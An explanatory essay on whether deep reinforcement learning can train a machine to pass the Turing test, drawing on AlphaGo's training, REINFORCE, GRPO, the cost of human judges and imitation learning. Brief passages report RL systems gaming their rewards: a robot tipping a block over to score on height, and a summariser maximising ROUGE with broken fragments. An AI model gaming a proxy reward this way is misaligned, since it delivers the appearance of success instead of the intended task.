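# Deep reinforcement learning without a computable value function: the case of the Turing test

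## The question and the reinforcement-learning terms behind it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network takes actions, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts its settings to score higher later. The method became famous in early 2016 through AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four games to one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2016) put the audience for that match at about 200 million.

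In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016), two of the program's makers, hoped that the same general-purpose methods would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Others wondered how well the methods would work on problems that were not games. A program can work out the winner of a finished game of Go from the board, but no program can work out in the same way whether a conversation would pass as human, as the Turing test requires. In 2016 it was an open question whether deep reinforcement learning could train a machine for that test at all, though language models have since done well in some versions of it.

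### One game and one conversation

Reinforcement learning uses the same terms to describe a game of Go and a typed conversation between a machine and a person who wants to find out whether their partner is human. At every moment the learner is in some situation, or *state*, written *s*, which is the stones on the board in Go and the transcript so far in the conversation. It then takes an *action*, written *a*, by placing a stone or sending a reply.

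The *policy*, written *p*(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in a given state *s*. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A conversational policy takes in the transcript and outputs probabilities for what to write next.

The *reward* is the number that the learner receives for its actions and is trained to maximize. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, set it to zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is a *verifiable reward*, one that a program can compute by checking the output. The obvious counterpart for the Turing test conversation is zero for every reply, then +1 if the questioner takes the machine for a person and −1 if not.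 Here a person has to act as the *judge*, who gives the verdict that becomes the reward.

The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment to the end. If a game's only reward comes at the end, the return of every move is the final result, which Silver and colleagues write as *z*. If the program blunders on move 20 but wins, the blunder has a return of +1, the same as the best move of the game. A clumsy reply early in a conversation that ends well is also credited with the good result. These errors in credit average out only over many games or conversations.

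The *value function* gives the return that the learner can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy from there on:

*v*ᵖ(*s*) = E[ *z* | the state is *s*, and *p* chooses all later actions ]

Suppose the policy plays both sides from a certain position, and the player whose turn it is wins 70 per cent of the games. The value of the position is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. A half-finished transcript has the same value if 70 per cent of questioners would end up saying "human".

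Go also has an *optimal* value function, *v*\*, which gives the result from each position if both sides play perfectly. The rules determine it, and in principle a computer could find it by working back from every possible ending, but Go has too many possible games for this to work in practice. Silver and colleagues give figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves. Chess, with about 35 moves per position and 80 per game, has roughly 10¹²³.

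One more quantity matters once training starts from a policy that already behaves well. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy *p* and a starting policy *p*₀ in the same state it is

KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σₐ *p*(*a*|*s*) · log [ *p*(*a*|*s*) / *p*₀(*a*|*s*) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as they differ more. If the starting policy chose evenly between two replies and the trained one picks the first 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The same calculation applies to two candidate moves in Go. AlphaGo's published training formulas contain no divergence term, and there is little need for one in Go, because a win counts the same even if the moves look odd. In conversation,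 odd wording can reveal that the speaker is a machine, so there is more reason to keep the policy near its starting point.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

The first stage was *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human behaviour and uses no reward. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, to predict the human player's move. It was right in 57.0 per cent of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from other groups. They also trained a much cruder policy that was right only 24.2 per cent of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of the large network's 3 milliseconds.

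The second stage was reinforcement learning by self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusted the network's weights, ρ, for each move by an amount

Δρ ∝ *z* · ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂ρ

The derivative gives the direction to change the weights to make the chosen move more likely. Multiplying by *z* makes every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely. The formula uses only the result of the game and the network's own probabilities. The new policy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation policy. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move.

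Only the third stage produced a value function, and it was an approximate one. Silver and colleagues trained a separate *value network* to predict, from a position, who would win if the self-play policy played both sides. They first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Silver and Hassabis wrote that position evaluation at this level was a problem "so hard it was believed to be impossible".

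During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. The policy network narrowed the choice of moves, and the program scored the resulting positions both with the value network and by playing quickly to the end with the crude policy. Scoring with the value network alone was enough to beat every other Go program, but using both methods worked better. The search worked better with the imitation policy than with the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses that DeepMind trained AlphaGo in several phases, not end to end, and gave its search some hand-crafted features.

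### The Turing test as a training task

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

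Most later discussion uses simpler versions. In the *three-party* test, the interrogator converses with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. In the *two-party* test, the interrogator converses with one partner and says "human" or "machine". The choice of test affects what a reward would mean. In the three-party test, an interrogator who cannot tell the difference will be right half the time, which gives a fixed baseline, but the machine's score also depends on how convincing the human witness was. In the two-party test, an interrogator who says "human" to everyone would give every policy a reward of +1.

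Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough for an average interrogator to have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine that just meets this forecast loses 70 per cent of its games, so with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its expected reward at the start of a conversation is −0.4.

In all these versions, a person gives the verdict at the end. Checking the individual answers for correctness cannot replace that verdict. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low, but both the delay and the error are what one might expect from a person.

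Turing also considered teaching a machine by rewards and punishments. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, receives a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He concluded that rewards could be only part of the teaching at best. AlphaGo's training fits this rather well, since the imitation stage gave the network a correct answer for every position, while self-play gave it one result per game.

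### The sceptical argument

From these pieces one can build a simple case against using the method for the Turing test:

1. Deep reinforcement learning needs a value function that can be computed.
2. No such function exists for being taken for human.
3. So deep reinforcement learning cannot train a machine to be taken for human.

A reader of the AlphaGo announcements had some reason to grant the first premise. The value network was one of the program's two main novelties, and Silver wrote that DeepMind's agents must "continually make value judgements" to choose good actions over bad. The Atari programs that preceded AlphaGo worked by estimating the total reward to be expected after each action. The second premise seems even more plausible. The rules of Go determine the value of every position, even if nobody can calculate it, but no such rules determine the value of a transcript. Whether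 the interrogator's verdict is "human" depends on what the interrogator asks next, what that person expects of a machine, and how the other witness behaves. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

Much of the actual debate was less precise than this. In January 2016, commenters in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* on the discussion forum LessWrong argued over how much the program showed about AI in general. One held that games suit the method because a program can generate its own training data by playing itself, and that tasks with less data and a vaguer specification were the next hurdle. Another pointed out that rewards are easy to handle in Go because the whole board is visible and games are short, so one can play to the end and then assign the result to all the positions. Both questioned where the data and clean results would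 come from in other tasks, but neither claimed that the method could not work there.

### Composing music with a learned judge

A second LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, ran during the match in March 2016 and came closer to the problem. It is only a sample of the debate, and the question did not start there. One participant reported that a friend with experience of machine composition thought tools for Go would also suit design tasks such as writing good music. Someone replied that one could first train a network to predict the next note of existing songs, as AlphaGo was first trained to predict human moves, and then use reinforcement learning to make songs that people like more probable.

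The objection was that people cannot judge conversations as quickly as AlphaGo could play games against itself. Training the value network alone used 30 million separate games. If each had been a five-minute conversation with a human interrogator, the conversations would have taken 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years without a break.

The answer in the thread granted that the scheme would need a lot of human input and proposed a way to reduce the amount. The system could learn to predict what people like and use those predictions to judge its songs. Occasionally it would try songs on real listeners, check its predictions against their reactions, and improve the predictions. People would then be needed only to train and check the predictor.

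Other commenters suggested different sources of feedback. One proposed learning from large collections of existing songs, so that the program wouldn't have to compose a piece before learning from it. Another thought that listeners on a streaming service could supply the quality labels. A third mentioned adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. A more doubtful commenter thought AlphaGo's third stage was the hard one to copy, because it would require generating millions of random symphonies, each labeled good or bad.

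*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a later test of the proposal with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. The experimenter trained a network to predict the overall quality of a piece, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. The music did not get better, perhaps because there were too few ratings, although similar quality predictors later succeeded with text.

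## What is missing: a value function, a reward, or a cheap judge

AlphaGo is a counterexample to the sceptical argument's premise that deep reinforcement learning needs a value function that a program can compute. DeepMind only estimated the values of unfinished Go positions, and the self-play policy first learned to win without these estimates, though it needed a result for every game. A Turing test conversation also ends with a result, but a person has to supply it, which is slow and expensive.

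### Estimating a value from samples

A value is an average over possible futures, so anyone who can sample those futures can estimate it. A program can play a Go position to the end many times and average the results. According to Silver and colleagues, this method had produced superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but only weak amateur play in Go. The method would also work for a half-finished transcript. One could give the transcript to 100 interrogators, let each continue the conversation with the machine, and count how many say "human". If the true share is 70 per cent, the measured share has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

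A neural network makes such estimates much cheaper once it has learned from enough results. AlphaGo's value network, with weights θ, took in a position and output a guess *v*(*s*) at the final result. After each guess, the training procedure changed the weights by

Δθ ∝ (*z* − *v*(*s*)) · ∂*v*(*s*)/∂θ

If the result *z* was better than the guess, the update raised the guess for that position and similar ones. The update formula uses one sampled result and doesn't need the true value. Results from similar positions vary, so the guesses settle near the average result, which is the value.

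The training positions had to be varied as well as numerous. Silver and colleagues let the imitation policy play the opening of each game, inserted one random legal move, and let the self-play policy finish. They kept only the position right after the random move. A single evaluation by the trained network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the self-play policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

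Even these guesses were only for games between copies of the self-play policy. DeepMind used them as a substitute for the optimal value *v*\*.

### Learning from sampled rewards alone

The value network learned from games played by the finished self-play policy, so it did not exist when that policy first trained. The policy learned by REINFORCE, a method that *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) had described 24 years earlier.

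The method follows from a short derivation. Let *c* be a complete conversation, including the verdict, and *P*(*c*) its probability when the machine's policy has weights ρ. If *z*(*c*) is the reward, the expected reward is

*J* = Σ *P*(*c*) · *z*(*c*)

with the sum running over all possible conversations. Training should move the weights in the direction that increases *J*. The derivative of log *P* equals the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, so

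∂*J*/∂ρ = Σ *z*(*c*) · ∂*P*(*c*)/∂ρ = Σ *P*(*c*) · *z*(*c*) · ∂ log *P*(*c*)/∂ρ

The last expression is an average over conversations, which one can estimate by holding some conversations and averaging *z* · ∂ log *P*/∂ρ. It still seems to require a model of the interrogator, because *P*(*c*) depends on what the interrogator writes. But *P*(*c*) is a product of the machine's probabilities for its replies and the interrogator's probabilities for the questions and the verdict. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The interrogator's terms do not contain ρ, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is

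∂*J*/∂ρ = E[ *z* · Σₜ ∂ log *p*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)/∂ρ ]

where *t* numbers the machine's replies. This is the rule that DeepMind used for self-play, with replies in place of moves. It requires the verdict and the machine's own probabilities, and nothing else. The verdict can be a bare yes or no from someone who cannot explain it.

Williams notes that the expected reward is a well-defined function of the weights, even though the learner does not know it. He proves that the average update points in a direction that increases this function. The proof assumes that the same behaviour earns the same average reward throughout training. That assumption would fail if interrogators gradually learned the machine's habits, and the policy would then have to keep adapting to them.

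A small example illustrates the rule. Suppose that a machine has two possible replies to a question and a single weight *w*. It chooses reply B with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), a *sigmoid* function, and otherwise chooses reply A. Interrogators take the machine for human 30 per cent of the time after reply A and 60 per cent after reply B. For simplicity, the reward is 1 for the verdict "human" and 0 for "machine".

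For this kind of policy, the derivative of the log probability is 1 − *p* when the machine chooses B and −*p* when it chooses A. If *w* starts at zero, both replies are equally likely and the derivatives are +0.5 and −0.5. The table lists the four possible outcomes. Its last column includes a correction, which is explained in the next part.

| Reply and verdict | Probability | Update | Update with a baseline of 0.45 |
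|---|---|---|---|
| A, "machine" | 0.35 | 0 | +0.225 |
| A, "human" | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| B, "machine" | 0.20 | 0 | −0.225 |
| B, "human" | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.275 |
| Average | | +0.075 | +0.075 |

The average update is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same answer. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3*p*, and the slope of the sigmoid at this point is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, so the derivative is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. This calculation requires the two success rates, which REINFORCE does not need. Adding 0.075 to *w* raises the probability of the better reply from 50 to about 51.9 per cent. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average update would be twice as large.

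### Baselines and group averages

The updates in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.33, much larger than their average, and many are zero or have the wrong sign. It would take about 76 conversations for the average update to be two standard errors above zero, and that is only enough to tell which way to move one weight.

Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward reduces this noise. A baseline *b* is a number that does not depend on the reply the machine has just chosen, and the update becomes (*z* − *b*) · ∂ log *p*/∂ρ. The average update stays the same because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero and the *b* term averages to zero. In the example, the average reward is 0.45. Using it as the baseline reduces the standard deviation to about 0.24 and the number of conversations from 76 to 40.

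A baseline can also affect which policy the learner ends up with. Williams considers a learner with two choices that both earn positive rewards. Without a baseline, whichever choice the learner tries becomes more likely, and by bad luck the policy can settle on the worse one. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better choice.

The value function is a natural baseline because it gives the expected return from the current state. Training then makes replies that do better than expected more likely and replies that do worse less likely. As a baseline, the value function speeds up learning but does not define what the policy learns to do. Sutton (1999) reported that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions, and that learning a value function seemed essential for rapid learning.

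The difference was smaller for AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues first trained the self-play policy with a baseline of zero, then repeated the training with the value network as the baseline, and performance improved slightly. One likely reason is that the rewards of +1 and −1 average close to zero when the two players are about equally strong, so zero was already a reasonable baseline.

Training for language models long relied on a separate value network. The usual method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of policy-gradient learning that limits the size of each update. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted methods for training on human preferences. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the limit on updates but drops the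 value network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The procedure scores them all and gives response *i* the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a judge accepts one of five responses as human. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful response gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Training makes the successful response more likely and the others less likely. The group average replaces the value function, so no network has to learn to predict the average reward.

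If the judges are people, GRPO requires more work from them, because each prompt needs several verdicts. When all the responses in a group receive the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that group, since every reward equals the average.

### Four situations

Aside from the value function, tasks differ mainly in where the reward comes from. In Go, a program can compute the reward, and self-play produces both wins and losses often because the policy faces opponents of similar strength. Training mainly requires computer time.

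In the Turing test, the only way to get the reward is to ask people. The standard of success is still clear, because the test defines success by the interrogator's verdict. Once an organiser has decided who the interrogators are, how long they talk and what they know about machines, every conversation has a definite result.

In theorem proving, a reward can be computable but rare. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean without human judgement, but a weak prover may fail thousands of times before it finds a valid proof. Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* illustrates the problem with an imaginary learner that has to answer arithmetic questions but at first outputs random characters. It receives a reward of −1 for millions of turns before it gives a correct answer by luck, and it needs billions more turns to work out what is going on.

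Group averages do not remove this difficulty. If a prover succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of containing no success. One remedy is to reward partial progress, but this can teach the wrong behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it.

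How often success occurs depends on the policy as well as the task. A theorem that one prover almost never proves may be easy for a better one. A machine that every interrogator recognises at once would receive only "machine" verdicts, so rewards in the Turing test can be rare and also take a lot of human time to collect. This is a strong reason to begin with imitation, as AlphaGo did.

There is no agreed standard for good music. Researchers can ask people for ratings, but listeners disagree, and more ratings do not settle whose taste should count. A researcher could choose a definite target, such as the average rating from users of one streaming service, and measure it by asking people, as in the Turing test. But some musicians and listeners would reject that target as a definition of good music.

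Replacing human judgement with a formula may not help either, because a model can score well on the formula while writing text that people find poor. Irpan reports that in 2017, researchers at the software company Salesforce used reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that scored highly on ROUGE, an automatic measure that is easy to compute. The resulting model had the highest ROUGE score of those they compared, but it wrote broken sentence fragments, and they chose a different model.

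### The cost of asking people

The sceptical argument is more convincing if one restates it as a claim about cost:

1. Deep reinforcement learning needs a very large number of rewards.
2. In the Turing test, each reward takes several minutes of a person's time.
3. So training a machine for the test this way costs too much.

Irpan's examples support the first premise, at least for the methods of 2018. He notes that most of these methods treat the reward as an *oracle*, which returns a score on request without the learner needing to know how. An interrogator could supply these scores, but would have to do so very often. One of the best Atari programs of the time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores on games that most people pick up within minutes. Other programs needed far more. A computer can generate game frames quickly and easily, but Irpan expected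 reinforcement learning to struggle wherever experience was harder to get.

AlphaGo's self-play gives a rough idea of the cost for conversation. Silver and colleagues trained the policy on 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in all. It took one day on 50 graphics processors. If each game were a five-minute conversation with a human interrogator, the training would take

1,280,000 × 5 minutes = 6.4 million minutes ≈ 107,000 hours

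This is about 12 years of uninterrupted conversation, or 53 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. To finish in one day, as DeepMind did, the organisers would need more than 4,400 simultaneous conversations around the clock. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, the interrogators would cost 1.6 million dollars. In the three-party test, a human witness also takes part in every conversation, which doubles the hours and the wages.

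The total of 107,000 hours is high, but it is only about 4 per cent of the 2.5 million hours that the value network's games would have required. A sceptic who assumes the machine needs an AlphaGo-style value network therefore overestimates the time required by a factor of more than 20. A large company could pay for 107,000 hours if it wanted the result badly enough, but the cost would probably rule the experiment out for a university group.

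Conversation could need more or fewer games than AlphaGo did. Human verdicts are noisier than Go results, since two interrogators can disagree about the same transcript. Researchers also rarely succeed with a single training run. Irpan warns that learning a policy usually takes more samples than people expect. But a policy that already converses well might need only small changes.

Old verdicts are also of limited use, because the derivation of REINFORCE averages over conversations held by the current policy. Verdicts on an earlier version do not directly give the right update for a later one, so interrogators would have to stay available throughout training. One attractive alternative is to use human verdicts to train a stand-in judge, which can then score as many new conversations as training requires. Another is to let other models play the interrogator.

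### One verdict for many replies

The verdict comes after the last reply, but training has to adjust the probabilities of all the replies. The *credit assignment* problem is working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Williams's rule multiplies the derivatives for all the replies by the same reward, so one revealing reply at the end counts against the nine convincing ones before it. Such errors cancel out only over many conversations, as with a blunder in a game of Go that the program goes on to win. Williams reports that learning was especially slow in tasks with several steps.

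An extension of the two-reply example shows how slow this learning is. The machine now chooses between reply A and reply B ten times in a row, using the same weight *w* each time, and only the last choice affects the verdict. The nine irrelevant choices leave the average update at 0.075 but add a lot of noise. Even with the baseline, it takes about 436 conversations instead of 40 to get the average update two standard errors above zero. If each conversation lasts five minutes, finding the right direction for one weight takes about 36 hours of interrogation.

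A value function would help here. Suppose a network predicts a 70 per cent chance of the verdict "human" before a reply and 40 per cent after it. The 30-point drop can then be attributed to that reply during training, without waiting for the conversation to end. Such a predictor is a *critic*, and Williams noted in 1992 that learners were already commonly combined with critics to handle delayed rewards. But a critic also has to learn from verdicts, so it saves interrogators' time only if its predictions become useful early enough.

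Interrogators could also rate each reply as they read it, which would give the policy ten scores per conversation instead of one and take little extra time. This might make them more suspicious, though, and the policy would then be training for a somewhat different test. Another option is to stop at a given point in the transcript, have the machine write several alternative replies, and continue the conversation from each with a new interrogator. Other things being equal, differences in the verdicts would show which reply was best. But with ten stopping points and eight replies at each, a single transcript would require 80 further conversations.

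Much of the work on language models avoids the problem by shortening the task. Liu and colleagues explain that many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem and the whole response as one action with one reward. This leaves no credit to share between turns, but the reward ignores what a reply leads to. A machine that claims to have grown up in Lisbon may sound natural at that moment, but the interrogator may ask about Lisbon next. The policy needs a later verdict to learn whether the claim was a good idea.

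### The "Reward is enough" thesis

After AlphaGo's matches, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made a much broader claim for reward. It proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as means of maximising reward. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to see, remember, plan and talk to people.

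The authors accept that one can design a reward to produce almost any particular behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that a learner pursuing a simple reward in a rich environment will develop a wide range of abilities as by-products. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, yet it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence. Their other examples include high scores in Atari games and successful grips by robots, which machines can also measure automatically.

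The thesis leaves the most demanding part of the problem unsolved for the Turing test. Silver and colleagues allow people to supply the reward, for example through ratings or questionnaires, and say this can express a vague goal such as "I'll know it when I see it". In a footnote, they suggest that occasional human inspection could determine how clean the robot's kitchen is. They offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner will need. So even if reward is enough to produce the required abilities, someone still has to provide the rewards, and Silver and colleagues don't say how many that would take.

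Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much, since many rewards would lead to similar general abilities. This is plausible for skills such as perception and planning, which help with almost any goal. Passing for human is different, because it can require a machine to hide its abilities. A reward for correct answers gives a learner no incentive to imitate the slow, wrong addition in Turing's example. The learner would need a reward that depends on whether people take it for a human.

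Alexander's reply concerns the ability to design reinforcement-learning systems, which the 2021 paper does not discuss. People can design them, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well. If reward is enough for every ability, some environment must reward a learner for designing good learners. But a reward for every new design would encourage the learner to produce simple designs as fast as possible. Alexander argues that, to prevent this, the environment would need to measure how good each design is. An indirect reward might not work either, because the learner could find a way to earn it without designing anything. He takes no position on whether machines will eventually master the task.

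His objection exposes an unstated assumption of the thesis, that someone or something can score the behaviour, but does not refute the thesis. This assumption is less of a problem for the Turing test than for the design of learners, because the interrogator's verdict is already the score. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), another reply, disputes that a single number can represent everything an intelligent agent has to pursue. That objection is stronger for music, where originality and beauty may conflict, than for a test that ends with one yes-or-no verdict.

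## Learning to converse by imitating people

Imitation learning uses records of what people wrote, and the internet holds billions of them, so it doesn't need human verdicts. A program can calculate how much probability a policy gave to the words a person wrote next. Developers train language models this way before any reinforcement learning, just as DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy to imitate human players' moves.

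### Next-word prediction as imitation

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state *s* is the text so far and the action *a* is the next token. For a human text *c*, training reduces the *log loss*

−Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) = −log *p*(*c*)

The two sides are equal because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A token the model gave a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 1 per cent adds 4.61.

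Let *h*(*c*) be the probability that people write the text *c*. The average loss over human text is then

E[−log *p*(*c*)] = Σ *h*(*c*) · log [1/*h*(*c*)] + Σ *h*(*c*) · log [*h*(*c*)/*p*(*c*)] = *H*(*h*) + KL(*h* ‖ *p*)

The first term, *H*(*h*), is the entropy of human text and does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence from human text to the model. This divergence is zero only if the model produces every text exactly as often as people do, in which case nobody could tell the two apart from the text alone.

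A model with a small divergence can still send replies that reveal it is a machine. Suppose a model writes like a person 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sends something no person would write. Each human reply then has 0.9 times the probability it has when a person is writing, so the divergence per reply is log(1/0.9), about 0.105. But 65 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one reply no person would write. The divergence would be infinite with the two distributions in the opposite order, KL(*p* ‖ *h*). A program cannot compute this divergence from recorded text, because the calculation requires the probability that people would write the model's replies.

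### Compounding error

During training, the text before each token always comes from people. In a live conversation, the model continues from its own earlier replies, and one odd reply can lead to a situation that does not appear in the training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learned policy departs from the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over *T* steps, the policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε.

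With ε = 0.01 and 20 turns, the bound is 400 × 0.01 = 4 bad turns. Since ε is an average over the turns, all the error could fall on the first reply, which would then go wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the policy never recovers, one conversation in five consists of 20 bad turns, and the average is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which equals the bound. If the errors are spread evenly over the turns and the policy still never recovers, the average is about 2. If a bad reply had no effect on later ones, the average would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

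Language models do show this kind of feedback. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes it in Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in a board game. A language model imitates the style of its own previous messages, so one short or incoherent message makes others more likely.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first policy learns from the expert's records. It then acts by itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. This adds situations caused by the learner's own mistakes to the training data.

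Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger's extra cost is at most *u*·*T*·ε plus a term that does not grow with *T*. Here ε is the error in situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1, the main term in the 20-turn example is 0.2 instead of 4. DAgger also did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person supplying the answers, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program supplying them.

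In conversation, DAgger would require people to read the machine's unfinished transcripts and write what they would say next. Its benefit depends on whether a good reply can repair a bad one. After an interrogator reads a plainly mechanical reply, a person who takes over may be unable to rescue the conversation. If one mistake can spoil all 20 turns, *u* is 20 and the main term returns to 4.

### When length does not matter

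The quadratic bound treats imitation as a series of separate predictions and counts the wrong ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for many policies trained with the log loss. Because the log loss of a text depends on the probability of the whole text, training fits the distribution of complete conversations. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining difference by the squared Hellinger distance,

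*D*² = Σ ( √*p*(*c*) − √*h*(*c*) )²

which is zero when the model and the expert agree exactly. Suppose that training chooses among *M* possible policies and that one of them is the expert's. With *n* recorded conversations, *D*² is then at most 2 · log(*M*/δ)/*n*, except with a small probability δ. The length of the conversations does not appear in this formula.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4*R* · *D*², where *R* is the range of the total reward. The quadratic penalty disappears under three conditions:

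- The total reward for a conversation stays within a fixed range.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The set of possible policies includes the expert's.

If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with the number of steps, and so does the bound, but only linearly.

People do not always answer the same question in the same way. For such experts, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many conversations. The length of a conversation still does not matter if the only reward is a verdict at the end, as in the Turing test. With a reward for every reply, the number of conversations needed is again quadratic in length in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method avoids this quadratic growth in general, even one that can consult the expert during training,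 as DAgger does.

Experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with their theory. Policies that imitated a trained expert network did not fall further behind it in longer episodes of a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider. But in a task of closing brackets in the right order, they fell further behind as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complex for longer strings.

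They gave each imitator the same network design as its expert, which guaranteed that the imitator could represent the expert exactly. Nobody can guarantee this when the experts are human writers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when even the best available model differs from the source of the data. If the best model's squared distance from the source is ε², next-token training can produce a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the number of tokens. Over 500 tokens, an ε² of 0.001 could grow to about 0.5. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Another statistical method avoids it but takes an impractical amount of computation.

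These worst-case results suggest that compounding error should shrink as models become better able to represent human writing, but they do not show that a particular chatbot gets worse as a conversation goes on. The guarantees also apply only to conversations like those in the records. People rarely have to prove to a stranger that they are human, so training on ordinary chat may prepare a model poorly for an interrogator's questions.

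### Google's Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) tested how well a model could converse on any topic by imitating people. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they trained a model called Meena to predict replies in public social media conversations. They used 867 million examples, each with a reply and up to seven preceding turns, totalling about 40 billion words. They filtered out messages from any author whose username contained "bot". The largest model had 2.6 billion parameters and trained for 30 days on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

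They tracked progress by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average log loss per token. The best model reached a perplexity of 10.2 on text it had not seen. On average, its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

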